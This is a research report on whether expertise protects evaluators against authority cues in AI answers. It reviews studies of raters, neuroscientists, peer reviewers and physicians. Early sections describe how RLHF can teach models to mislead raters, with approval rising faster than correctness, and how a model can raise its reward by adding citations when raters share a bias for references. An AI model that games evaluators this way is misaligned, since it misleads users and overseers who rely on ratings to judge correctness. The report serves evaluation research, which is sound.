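# How expert and lay evaluators respond to authority cues in AI answers

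## Authority cues, expert raters and how susceptibility is measured

Users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide whether to believe the answers they get. Paid raters score answers so that developers can compare models and train new ones. Neither group can check everything. A rater may have three minutes, no training in the subject and no access to the relevant journal, and will then rely on how the answer looks, such as whether it names a source, claims that specialists agree or adopts a professional's voice. These features are authority cues. They suggest that an answer comes from experts or has their backing, but do not themselves show that it is right.

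Researchers have tested authority cues on physicians, scholars, security analysts, paid raters and the general public. They are largely interested in whether professional knowledge protects evaluators against these cues. The answer matters in practice because developers use ratings to shape AI models, and expert ratings cost much more than lay ratings.

### From ratings to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. People first rate a collection of answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model predicts high ratings for its answers. Using a reward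 model saves money because training needs scores for far more answers than people could read.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between correctness, which developers want, and the ratings they collect. Establishing correctness usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much at scale, so developers collect judgments from individual people in a hurry. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that such people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns only from these ratings, so it has the same weaknesses.

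Rating errors that all raters share do more damage than errors that differ from rater to rater. Suppose that a rating is the sum of the answer's real quality, a private error that varies by rater, and a bonus *b* that all raters give to any answer with a reference. Over many ratings the private errors roughly cancel, but *b* remains. A reward model fitted to these ratings will predict *b* extra points for a reference, because it is trained to predict ratings. The language model can then raise its score by being correct more often or by citing more often, and citing is easier on a hard subject. Hiring more raters of the same kind only makes the estimate of *b* more precise, while hiring experts helps to the extent that their *b* is smaller. When Wen and colleagues ran this kind of training, approval rose much more than correctness.

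### Four kinds of cue

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether antibiotics help with a cold. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the plain answer below is wrong. Each of the other versions makes the same claim with one cue added. All the wording is invented, including the reference.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Yes. An antibiotic clears up a cold about two days sooner." |
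| Credential | "I have been a family doctor for twenty years. Yes, an antibiotic clears up a cold about two days sooner." |
| Citation | "Yes. An antibiotic clears up a cold about two days sooner (Harwell and Poole, *Annals of Community Practice*, 2021)." |
| Claimed consensus | "Yes. Infectious-disease specialists agree that an antibiotic clears up a cold about two days sooner." |
| Professional tone | "Yes. Antibiotic therapy shortens the symptomatic course of acute rhinopharyngitis by approximately two days." |

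Professional tone is a difficult authority cue to test because changing it means rewording the answer, while a reference can be added without changing the sentence. A reader who does not know that "acute rhinopharyngitis" means a cold may approve the answer out of respect or because they do not understand it, and an experimenter would want to tell these reasons apart.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, groups book citations, website references and quotations from famous people under authority bias, and treats the influence of majority opinion as a separate "bandwagon" effect. This report does count a claimed majority as an authority cue when its members ought to know the subject, as infectious-disease specialists ought to know about colds. "Most people find that antibiotics help" would not count, because it appeals to popularity.

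Researchers usually make cued answers by editing plain ones. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which also studies models as graders, instructed a language model to add one or two fabricated citations and scholarly jargon such as "peer-reviewed consensus" to a wrong answer without changing its factual claim. This method is easy and keeps the claim fixed, but it combines a citation, a claimed consensus and a professional tone in one text, so researchers can't tell which of them affected the grade.

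*Belief in Authority* (2026) raises the more general objection that cues inserted by experimenters, such as fake references or the words "I am an expert", are not very realistic. The objection has some merit, because a reference added to a two-line answer may look odd enough to put a careful reader on guard, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect of a well-made reference. With natural answers, however, the effect of the references is harder to isolate. A chatbot's answer with references will differ from its answer without them in length, detail and probably accuracy, and any of these could explain why raters prefer it.

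### Who counts as an expert

Whether someone is an expert depends on the task. A task expert has training and practice in exactly what the question calls for. An adjacent expert works in the same broad field but doesn't specialise in the task, and a lay evaluator has no professional training in the subject. On the question about colds, a family doctor is a task expert, an orthopaedic surgeon is an adjacent expert and a bookkeeper is a lay evaluator. On a question about repairing a torn knee ligament, the surgeon is the task expert and the family doctor is the adjacent expert.

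Papers often use the word "expert" more loosely. Wen and colleagues describe their evaluators as "expert human subjects". For questions about a long passage, they hired 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For computer programs, they recruited 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Experienced readers are a sensible choice for reading questions, but they are very different from radiologists examining X-rays, and a finding about one group of "experts" may not apply to the other.

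There is good reason to expect experts to resist authority cues, because they can check the content. Someone who knows that a virus causes colds can reject all five answers in the table without considering who backs them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Drawing on that literature, they report that people who lack expertise in a task rely more on AI, especially as the task gets harder. If people use cues in place of knowledge, experts should need them less.

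But experts also work in professions that run on deference. A physician cannot repeat the trials behind a treatment guideline, so she follows the guideline, and when she refers a patient to a specialist she generally accepts the specialist's report. Heeding sources is usually sensible, too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had physicians in dermatology judge whether the sources displayed by a medical chatbot supported its answers. Across 192 questions, the chatbot was right 92.9% of the time when a majority of the physicians found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Someone with nothing else to go on would do well to attend to that difference. (The comparison concerns sources that physicians had looked at and found supportive, which is more than the bare presence of a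 reference, and nobody assigned the support at random.)

An authority cue may influence an expert more than a layperson. The name of a respected journal or a specialist qualification means a lot to a physician and perhaps nothing to a bookkeeper. The physician learned to trust such cues among colleagues who seldom invent references. If a language model attaches references to wrong answers as readily as to right ones, their presence no longer indicates whether an answer is right, but she may keep trusting them for some time.

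Both expectations could hold for the same person. A physician has little need for a reference on a question she can answer from memory. But when a question is at the edge of her knowledge, she can't check the answer any better than anyone else, and her training has taught her to respect sources. So the difficulty of the questions in an experiment may matter as much as the participants' qualifications.

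### Approval of wrong answers

The simplest measure of susceptibility is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator approves:

False-positive rate = wrong answers approved ÷ all wrong answers judged

When raters use a scale, researchers have to define what counts as approval. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence in steps of 25% and counted anything above 50% as approval. The approval rate also depends on which wrong answers people see, since some errors are easier to spot than others. So when the team compared two models, they used only questions that both models had answered wrongly.

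A false-positive rate on its own does not isolate the cue. For that an experimenter needs the same answer with and without it:

Cue effect = approval rate with the cue − approval rate without the cue

One can compute this for wrong answers, where a positive value does harm, and separately for right ones, where it may do some good. The expertise gap then compares two groups of people:

Expertise gap = cue effect on wrong answers among lay evaluators − cue effect on wrong answers among experts

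The expertise gap is a difference of differences, because it subtracts a cue's effect on experts from its effect on lay evaluators. Suppose that a citation raises the false-positive rate from 40% to 60% among lay evaluators and from 5% to 12% among experts. The cue effects are 20 and 7 percentage points, so the expertise gap is 13 points. Experts have lower false-positive rates with and without the citation because they know more, but the gap measures only the difference in how much the citation changed each group's rate.

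The citation raised the lay evaluators' false approval rate by almost three times as many percentage points as the experts'. In relative terms, however, it affected the experts more, multiplying their false approvals by 2.4 and the lay evaluators' by 1.5. The right scale depends on the question. A developer counting bad ratings will care about percentage points, while someone asking whether the citation overcame the experts' scepticism may care more about the ratio.

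The gap is also hard to estimate because it combines the random error of four approval rates, while a single cue effect combines that of two. If the judgments are independent and about equally variable, measuring the gap as precisely as one cue effect takes twice as many judgments in each of twice as many conditions, or four times as many in total. Finding a statistically significant effect on lay people but not on experts does not establish a gap, because the experts' effect may have been nearly as large but measured less precisely.

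### Knowledge and scepticism

An evaluator can reach a low false-positive rate by knowing the subject or by distrusting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to separate the two. It treats each judgment as a comparison between how convincing the answer seems and a threshold, or criterion, that the evaluator has adopted. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, define discrimination as the distance between the two averages, in units of standard deviation:

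d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are right answers approved, as a share of all right answers, and false alarms are the false positives defined above. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. A d' of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov also give a measure of the criterion:

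c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] ÷ 2

A negative c means the evaluator leans toward approval, and a positive c means they lean toward rejection. Three hypothetical evaluators show why both numbers are needed.

| Evaluator | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

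Evaluators A and B approve wrong answers at the same rate, but A is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. C is no better at this than B and rejects most correct answers. In a study that used only wrong answers, C would still look like the safest evaluator, because it approves only a third as many of them as A.

Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the radiologist Garland drew attention to colleagues who classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement was puzzling until researchers found that it arose partly from differences in criterion, meaning that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

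An authority cue can shift an evaluator's criterion without changing d'. Suppose that a citation makes evaluator A more lenient by half a standard deviation. A's approval of wrong answers rises from 30% to about 49%, and approval of right answers from 90% to about 96%. The criterion shifted equally for both, but approval of right answers rose less because it was already close to 100%. This makes A look much more gullible about wrong answers than about right ones.

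The formula separates discrimination from leniency only if the convincingness of right answers and that of wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings but not with simple yes-or-no judgments. The formula also fails when an approval rate is 0% or 100%, which is a problem with experts, who may approve none of the ten wrong answers they see. One common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of answers, which turns 0 out of 10 into about 4.5%.

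### Measures of advice-taking

Much of the evidence on experts comes from a different kind of experiment, in which a person gives an answer, sees advice and may then revise. When the answer is a number, researchers often compute the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 scores 0.5. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the first estimate matters because a final answer close to the advice may mean that the advice persuaded the person or that they were already close to it. The measure doesn't account for the quality of the advice, so a high value can reflect good sense or automation bias, the tendency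 to accept a machine's output without checking it oneself.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do take quality into account. They set aside cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI. The rest divide according to who was right:

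Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the right one on right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Both measures should be high, and looking at only one can mislead. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on about 200 online participants, who used an AI to help sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87% and relative AI reliance was 29.59%. The paper takes the first figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the second is evidence against that. Participants who were wrong and received correct advice kept their answer 70.41% of the time. They therefore kept their first answer about equally often whether it was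 right or wrong, which looks much more like a general reluctance to change answers than an ability to judge the advice. Participants who also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict did somewhat better, keeping 69.45% of right answers and 61.13% of wrong ones.

Relative self-reliance is also hard to compare between experts and lay people, because it counts only questions that a person first got right. Experts get more questions right, including harder ones, so the two groups' scores are based on different questions. The measure can also exclude most decisions. When Chanda and colleagues applied it to their physicians, only 48 of 736 decisions qualified. The pair of measures cannot be used for ordinary rating work, because the rater sees the AI's answer straight away and never records an independent one.

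### What a full test needs

To test whether expertise protects against an authority cue, an experiment needs experts and lay people, right and wrong answers, and each answer with and without the cue. That makes eight conditions for a single cue, or twelve if experts from adjacent fields also take part. Researchers should randomly assign which version of an answer each person sees, and no one should judge the same answer twice. Everyone should have the same time and the same access to outside sources, because otherwise a difference between the groups may result from who was able to look things up.

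The table below completes the earlier invented example with approval rates for right answers.

| Evaluators | Answers | Approval without citation | Approval with citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | Wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Lay | Right | 70% | 85% |
| Expert | Wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Expert | Right | 90% | 92% |

Lay evaluators' d' was 0.78 with or without the citation, so the citation made them more willing to accept answers but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts' ratings shifted by fewer percentage points, but their d' fell from 2.93 to 2.58, so they became somewhat worse at telling the two apart. An experiment with only wrong answers would have shown the 13-point gap but not this difference in discrimination.

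Most studies fill only some of these cells. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to what participants knew. Chanda and colleagues tested physicians and had no lay group. Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after training, which differ in many ways besides their authority cues. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, the wrong answers were made more authoritative and the right ones casual and hedged, so either change could explain a grader's shift toward the wrong answer. A study of physicians alone can still measure a cue effect, though not whether lay people would have done worse. If a study uses only wrong answers, it can still find an expertise gap but can't show whether an expert knew the answer or distrusts every answer.

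## Scholars judging texts with irrelevant science or a famous author

An experiment that predates chatbots comes close to this full test. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked lay people and neuroscientists to rate good and bad explanations, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. The irrelevant material impressed the lay people but not the neuroscientists. More than a decade later, a finance journal sent one manuscript to finance researchers under different authors' names. The reviewers recommended rejection almost three times as often when the named author was unknown as when the author was a Nobel laureate. Both groups of experts were judging texts in or near their own subject, so expertise alone doesn't explain why only the neuroscientists resisted the irrelevant cue.

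### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues' participants read about a psychological finding and then rated an explanation of it from −3 to +3. One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation attributed this to people's trouble switching to someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. The neuroscience versions added the claim that brain scans trace the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, such jargon is irrelevant mainly because it puts what the description already said into neuroscientific terms.

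*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts', and experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without. The neuroscience also interacted with explanation quality, meaning that it affected good and bad explanations differently. A cue that mainly raises the ratings of bad explanations makes evaluators worse at distinguishing them from good ones.

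Weisberg and colleagues analysed each group separately, so they did not test the expertise gap itself. The expert group was also small, and each expert saw explanations either only with neuroscience or only without it. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* adds that nobody can say whether a given difference in satisfaction ratings is large or small. One possible yardstick is the difference in ratings between a real explanation and a restatement. Väth and colleagues put the original averages at 0.88 and −0.28, a difference of 1.16 points on a scale that spans six points.

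Väth and colleagues tested the gap directly in an online study of 430 people. Participants rated up to four explanations each and placed themselves on a scale from level 0, no high-school diploma, to level 5, a postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings among people at the lower levels, and this advantage shrank as expertise rose (p < 0.001). The published coefficients imply that the advantage reached zero at about level 3.3, between a degree in natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience, and that neuroscience lowered ratings above that point. This calculation assumes that each step up the scale has the same effect. Only the top two levels concern knowledge of the brain, so general education may account for some of the trend.

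The results were less favorable to experts than the original ones in two ways. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20, but Väth and colleagues found no reliable sign that this difference grew with expertise, and some experienced academics gave restatements two or three points out of three. The neuroscience did not help bad explanations detectably more than good ones, so its effect on less expert readers looked more like leniency than a reduced ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

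In other data, experts distinguished good explanations from bad ones more clearly. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. The two averages are about 1.2 standard deviations apart.

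The online study also had only 430 of its planned 1,000 participants, and only 84 of them were in the top two levels. Ratings varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations. An experiment that used only a few findings could therefore give quite different results depending on which ones the researchers picked.

Väth and colleagues had seen this kind of instability in the classroom. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised the bad one's only slightly, from −0.04 to 0.07. This pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings, and individual year groups varied a lot. The original student group had 22 members, although each rated several explanations.

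For lay people, at least, evidence for the basic effect extends beyond these samples. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that covers 60 experiments and about 13,800 participants and finds a mild but highly significant effect of neuroscience on lay ratings. Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, but several studies, including *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), indicate that length alone does not account for the appeal. This evidence concerns words, however. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook found little support for the popular claim that pictures of brains are especially persuasive.

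### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved in mid-career from pure mathematics to social science, where he thought researchers admired mathematics they could not follow. To test this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults who reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read two abstracts of well-cited papers, one about food sharing in a foraging community and one about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, saying that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and giving its equation. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

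Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
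| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The humanities and science groups differ by 7.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.3, so the data support a real gap but leave its size very uncertain. Eriksson's summary also lists medicine among the fields without the effect, but that group had only 16 people. Its margin of error is more than eight points either way, so medicine could have no effect or a larger one than the humanities.

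The abstracts were about anthropology and sociology, so people with social-science degrees had the most relevant training in the sample, and physicists were closer to lay readers. Yet the equation impressed the humanities and social-science group but not the scientists. Knowing the subject apparently helped less than knowing enough mathematics to see that the equation did not belong there. General research experience did not help either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

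Eriksson notes that he did not test this mechanism, and that people with science degrees may differ from the others in ways other than mathematical training. The experiment also used only good research, so it can't show whether the equation would have raised the ratings of a bad abstract. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, which gave them little reason to puzzle over an equation.

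### One manuscript under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) studied actual peer review in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two members of the team had written together. Vernon Smith, a winner of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 submitted reports. The manuscript named Smith, Inoua or nobody as corresponding author, and no version mentioned a second author. The team had not posted the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't find the names online.

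In some conditions the invitation also named the author, which affected who agreed to review. Of the people who replied, 38.5% accepted when the email named Smith and 30.7% when it named nobody. To keep this from distorting the results, the main comparison uses only the 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
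|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25.6 percentage points compared with no name, and Inoua's raised it by 17.2 points. These effects are very large for people reviewing in their own field. Personal favours are an unlikely explanation, because few of the reviewers can have known Smith, and their anonymous reports could not earn them his gratitude.

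The penalty for the unknown author may be smaller in ordinary practice, where the invitation often names the author. Among reviewers who knew from the start that the paper was Inoua's, 51.8% recommended rejection, which is not significantly different from the 48.2% for the anonymous version. Presumably the people most inclined to dismiss an unknown author had declined the invitation. Smith's advantage persisted, with 18.7% recommending rejection when both the invitation and the manuscript named him.

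Huber and colleagues point out several limits. They used only one paper in one field, and reviewers knew they were in a study of peer review, though not what it was about. Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial discrimination could have contributed to the results if reviewers knew or looked up the authors. The experiment also can't show whether the names made reviewers worse at separating good papers from bad ones, because it didn't include a second paper of known lower quality.

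In most other blind-review experiments, authors' names affected reviews, but the experiments differed on which authors benefited. Huber and colleagues describe a controlled comparison by Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) at a prominent computer-science conference. Four committee members reviewed each submission, and only two of them could see who wrote it. Those two were significantly more likely to favour papers from famous authors and from top universities and companies. Both pairs judged the same paper, so the quality of famous authors' papers can't by itself explain the difference. But the pairs may have differed in other ways, because reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid differently.

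Blank (1991) had earlier randomised two years of submissions to the *American Economic Review* in a similar way. Huber and colleagues report that, in Blank's study, showing reviewers the authors' names helped authors at middle-ranked institutions but made no significant difference for those at top-ranked departments, colleges or low-ranked universities. A simple preference for prestige would not produce that pattern. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer-science conferences and finds newcomers under-represented where reviewers see names, but conferences choose their own review system and may differ in other ways.

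### Knowledge of the cue

The results so far suggest that experts resist a cue when they know enough to see that it is irrelevant. A neuroscientist can tell that a phrase about the frontal lobe explains nothing, much as an engineer can tell that an equation has nothing to do with food sharing. A finance reviewer can't dismiss Smith's name as irrelevant in the same way, because good researchers do tend to write better papers. The manuscript was also evidently hard to judge on its own, since the reviewers who saw no name divided almost evenly between rejecting it and giving it another chance.

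An older comparison by Garfunkel and colleagues (1994), described by Huber and colleagues, fits this account. It found that a journal accepted brief reports more often when they came from prestigious institutions, but it found no such advantage for full-length manuscripts. A brief report gives reviewers less information, so they may rely more on reputation. However, the study didn't assign institutions to manuscripts at random, so the brief reports from prestigious institutions may simply have been better.

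The Doctor Fox lecture of 1973 is a much more famous example of listeners who could not check what they heard. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture psychiatrists and psychologists on mathematical game theory in physician education. According to the magazine Significance, they introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour and a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann. The actor knew nothing about the subject, but the audience asked many questions and gave him high ratings. In this report's terms, the listeners were at best adjacent experts, because the lecture concerned their profession but used mathematics from outside it.

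The lecture is weak evidence about the effect of credentials, though. Nobody gave the same talk without the invented biography, and the actor did not give a sound talk for comparison. His skill as a performer may have earned the ratings, whatever the audience thought of his qualifications. The audience could also have been satisfied with the lecture without believing it.

Peters and Ceci's 1982 study of psychology journals has a similar weakness. They resubmitted 12 published articles to the same journals with invented authors and institutions, and the journals rejected eight of the nine that no one recognised. Huber and colleagues note that if acceptance depended largely on chance, many of the articles would have failed the second time under any name.

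Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the manuscript's organisation and to its figures and tables, which were identical in every version. This is some evidence against the proposed explanation that reviewers used the name only to settle what they could not judge, since they could judge these features directly. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good overall impression affects the judgment of particular features, but say that their data can't test it.

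Huber and colleagues used citation counts to measure reviewers' experience and found no sign that it changed how much Smith's name affected their recommendations. This result does not rule out a large difference. They sorted reviewers into 85 citation bands, and the margin of error allows reviewers 40 bands apart to differ by about as much as the whole effect of Smith's name. Citation counts may also be a poor guide to how well someone could judge this particular paper.

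The two kinds of experiment differ in much more than the cue's relevance. Neuroscientists rated explanations of a few sentences, while finance reviewers wrote reports that could decide whether a journal published a paper. A direct test would give the same experts both cues on the same texts, for example irrelevant neuroscience in one version and a famous neuroscientist's name in another. It would strongly support the explanation if the experts ignored the neuroscience and followed the name, particularly when the text was hard to judge. Experiments that put source labels on medical advice vary the name in a similar way.

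### When deference is rational

Some people would say the finance reviewers did nothing wrong. A *Financial Times* column by Anjana Ahuja, reposted by the blog Equality by Lot (2022), mentions the argument that status is a reasonable short-cut because prizes are one measure of quality. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* reports a related point from the sociologist Robert Merton, who named the "Matthew effect" by which eminent scientists receive outsized credit. He argued that an outstanding scientist's next paper is easier to accept because others have already judged the average quality of that scientist's past work.

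A simple statistical model shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose that a reviewer reads a paper, forms an impression of its quality, and knows that the impression may be off. The best estimate then combines the impression with the average quality of the author's past papers:

Estimated quality = (1 − k) × impression + k × author's average

k = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the typical error in the reviewer's impression and τ is how much the author's papers vary in quality. Suppose the laureate's papers average 70 out of 100, the newcomer's average 50, and this paper strikes the reviewer as a 60. If the reviewer's errors are as large as the variation between papers, k is 0.5, and the estimate is 65 under the laureate's name and 55 under the newcomer's. A better reviewer, whose errors are half as large, has a k of 0.2 and estimates 62 and 58. Rational reviewers therefore rate the same paper differently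 under different names, but the gap shrinks as they get better at judging it themselves.

The model also applies to the irrelevant equation. A mathematician knows that papers with such an equation are no better than those without one, so the two averages are equal and the equation doesn't affect the rating, whatever the value of k. A reader who can't follow the equation may have noticed that papers with mathematics are often good, and may reasonably raise the rating a little, although that rule fails in this case. Expertise can help by making the reader's own impression more accurate or by correcting a false belief about what the cue indicates.

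The gap in rejection rates that Huber and colleagues found, 65.4% under Inoua's name and 22.6% under Smith's, does not show that the reviewers were irrational unless one also knows how accurate their own reading was. On the normal curve, the two rates lie about 1.15 standard deviations apart. Suppose rational reviewers share one standard for rejection and disagree only because of errors in their impressions. If those errors are as large as the variation between one author's papers, the model produces this gap when Smith's average paper is better than about 87% of Inoua's, which is believable for a Nobel laureate. If the errors are half as large, Smith's average paper would have to be better than about 99% of Inoua's, which is hard to believe.

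Evidence about how papers later fare would be more telling. If reviewers give famous names too much weight, they will accept weaker papers by famous authors and reject better ones by unknown authors. Among papers that were barely accepted, those by famous authors should then turn out worse. Card and DellaVigna (2020) made a similar comparison at four leading economics journals, using later citations to measure quality. Huber and colleagues report that papers by prominent authors later received substantially more citations than others, and that reviewers and editors seemed to hold prolific authors to a higher standard. This suggests that the journals gave an author's record too little weight.

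That conclusion depends on citations measuring quality, and fame may attract citations by itself. Card and DellaVigna surveyed economists and concluded that this effect did not explain the difference, but a survey of opinions is fairly weak evidence against it. Their result and Huber and colleagues' can both be true, since a prolific economist submitting to a top journal is a very different case from a Nobel laureate submitting to a younger finance journal.

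An experimenter could also change how useful the author's name is as evidence, for instance by telling reviewers that a computer had chosen it at random. Reviewers who use the name as evidence would then ignore it, while a halo effect might well persist. Another test would be to give some reviewers the data and more time, because a rational reviewer should rely less on the author's record as the paper becomes easier to check. The higher ratings for Smith's figures and tables look like bias by either standard, because a reviewer can see whether a table is clear without knowing who made it.

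Reviewers who each use an author's name rationally can still lead an editor to give it too much weight. An editor who knows the author and receives three reports, all partly based on the author's reputation, may treat them as independent judgments of the paper and so count that reputation four times. The shared bonus *b* for a reference causes the same problem in a developer's ratings. Hiding the name from reviewers lets the editor weigh it once. Hiding sources from paid raters would do the same for a developer, but the raters would lose any real evidence in the sources.

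## Physicians and security analysts told who the advice came from

Finance reviewers gave very different verdicts on one paper depending on the author's name. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, similarly varied the stated source of medical advice, telling some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The experiment recorded both what the physicians thought of the advice and whether they followed it when making a diagnosis. Radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed an AI had produced it, but the label made no detectable difference to whether they followed it. Radiologists and other physicians alike followed a lot of wrong advice. In a forecasting experiment, US national security professionals made the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to advice that would have helped them.

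### Eight chest X-rays

The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all practising in the United States or Canada. The radiologists were task experts, and the other physicians were adjacent experts, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

Each physician reviewed eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and written advice that listed findings and proposed a diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases, chosen at random, and inaccurate in the other two. Radiologists had prepared all of it, but some participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI" and the rest that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson". Both descriptions claimed a track record on par with experts, so the experiment compares two authority cues and can't show how either would compare with anonymous advice.

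Participants said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis and, if not, gave their own. Gaube and colleagues scored a response as correct if the physician agreed with accurate advice or disagreed with inaccurate advice, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. Their "diagnostic accuracy" therefore measures how often physicians accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. This overstates how well some patients would have fared, but it closely matches what a paid rater does.

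Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both pieces of bad advice and 28.3% rejected both. Among other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both. The rest accepted one, so radiologists accepted about 50% of the bad advice and other physicians about 62%. Scores were higher on accurate advice than on bad advice, by 40.1 percentage points for radiologists and 37.5 for other physicians, which means they accepted about 90% and 75% of the good advice, respectively. These rates allow a rough calculation of discrimination (d') and the criterion (c), where a negative value means a tendency to accept advice.

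| Physicians | Accurate advice accepted | Inaccurate advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 1.32 | −0.65 |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 75% | 62% | 0.37 | −0.50 |

The radiologists were much better at telling good advice from bad, but they were no more sceptical and, if anything, slightly more inclined to accept advice. The exact values aren't very informative because the calculation pools people and cases that differed a lot, but the difference in d' is large.

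Leaning toward acceptance was also sensible, because three-quarters of the advice was right. A physician who accepted everything would have scored 75%. The radiologists scored about 80% and the internal and emergency physicians about 66%, so the second group would have done better by not thinking about the advice at all. They accepted too much bad advice and also rejected about a quarter of the good advice. (They could not have known the proportions in advance, and a hospital would hardly want physicians to stop checking.)

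The main flaw in the experiment is that no group worked without advice. Random assignment shows that physicians scored much better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, but it doesn't show how much the accurate advice helped or how much the inaccurate advice hurt. If radiologists working alone would get 70% of these cases right, good advice added 20 points and bad advice took away 20. If they would get only 50% right, good advice added 40 points and bad advice did no harm.

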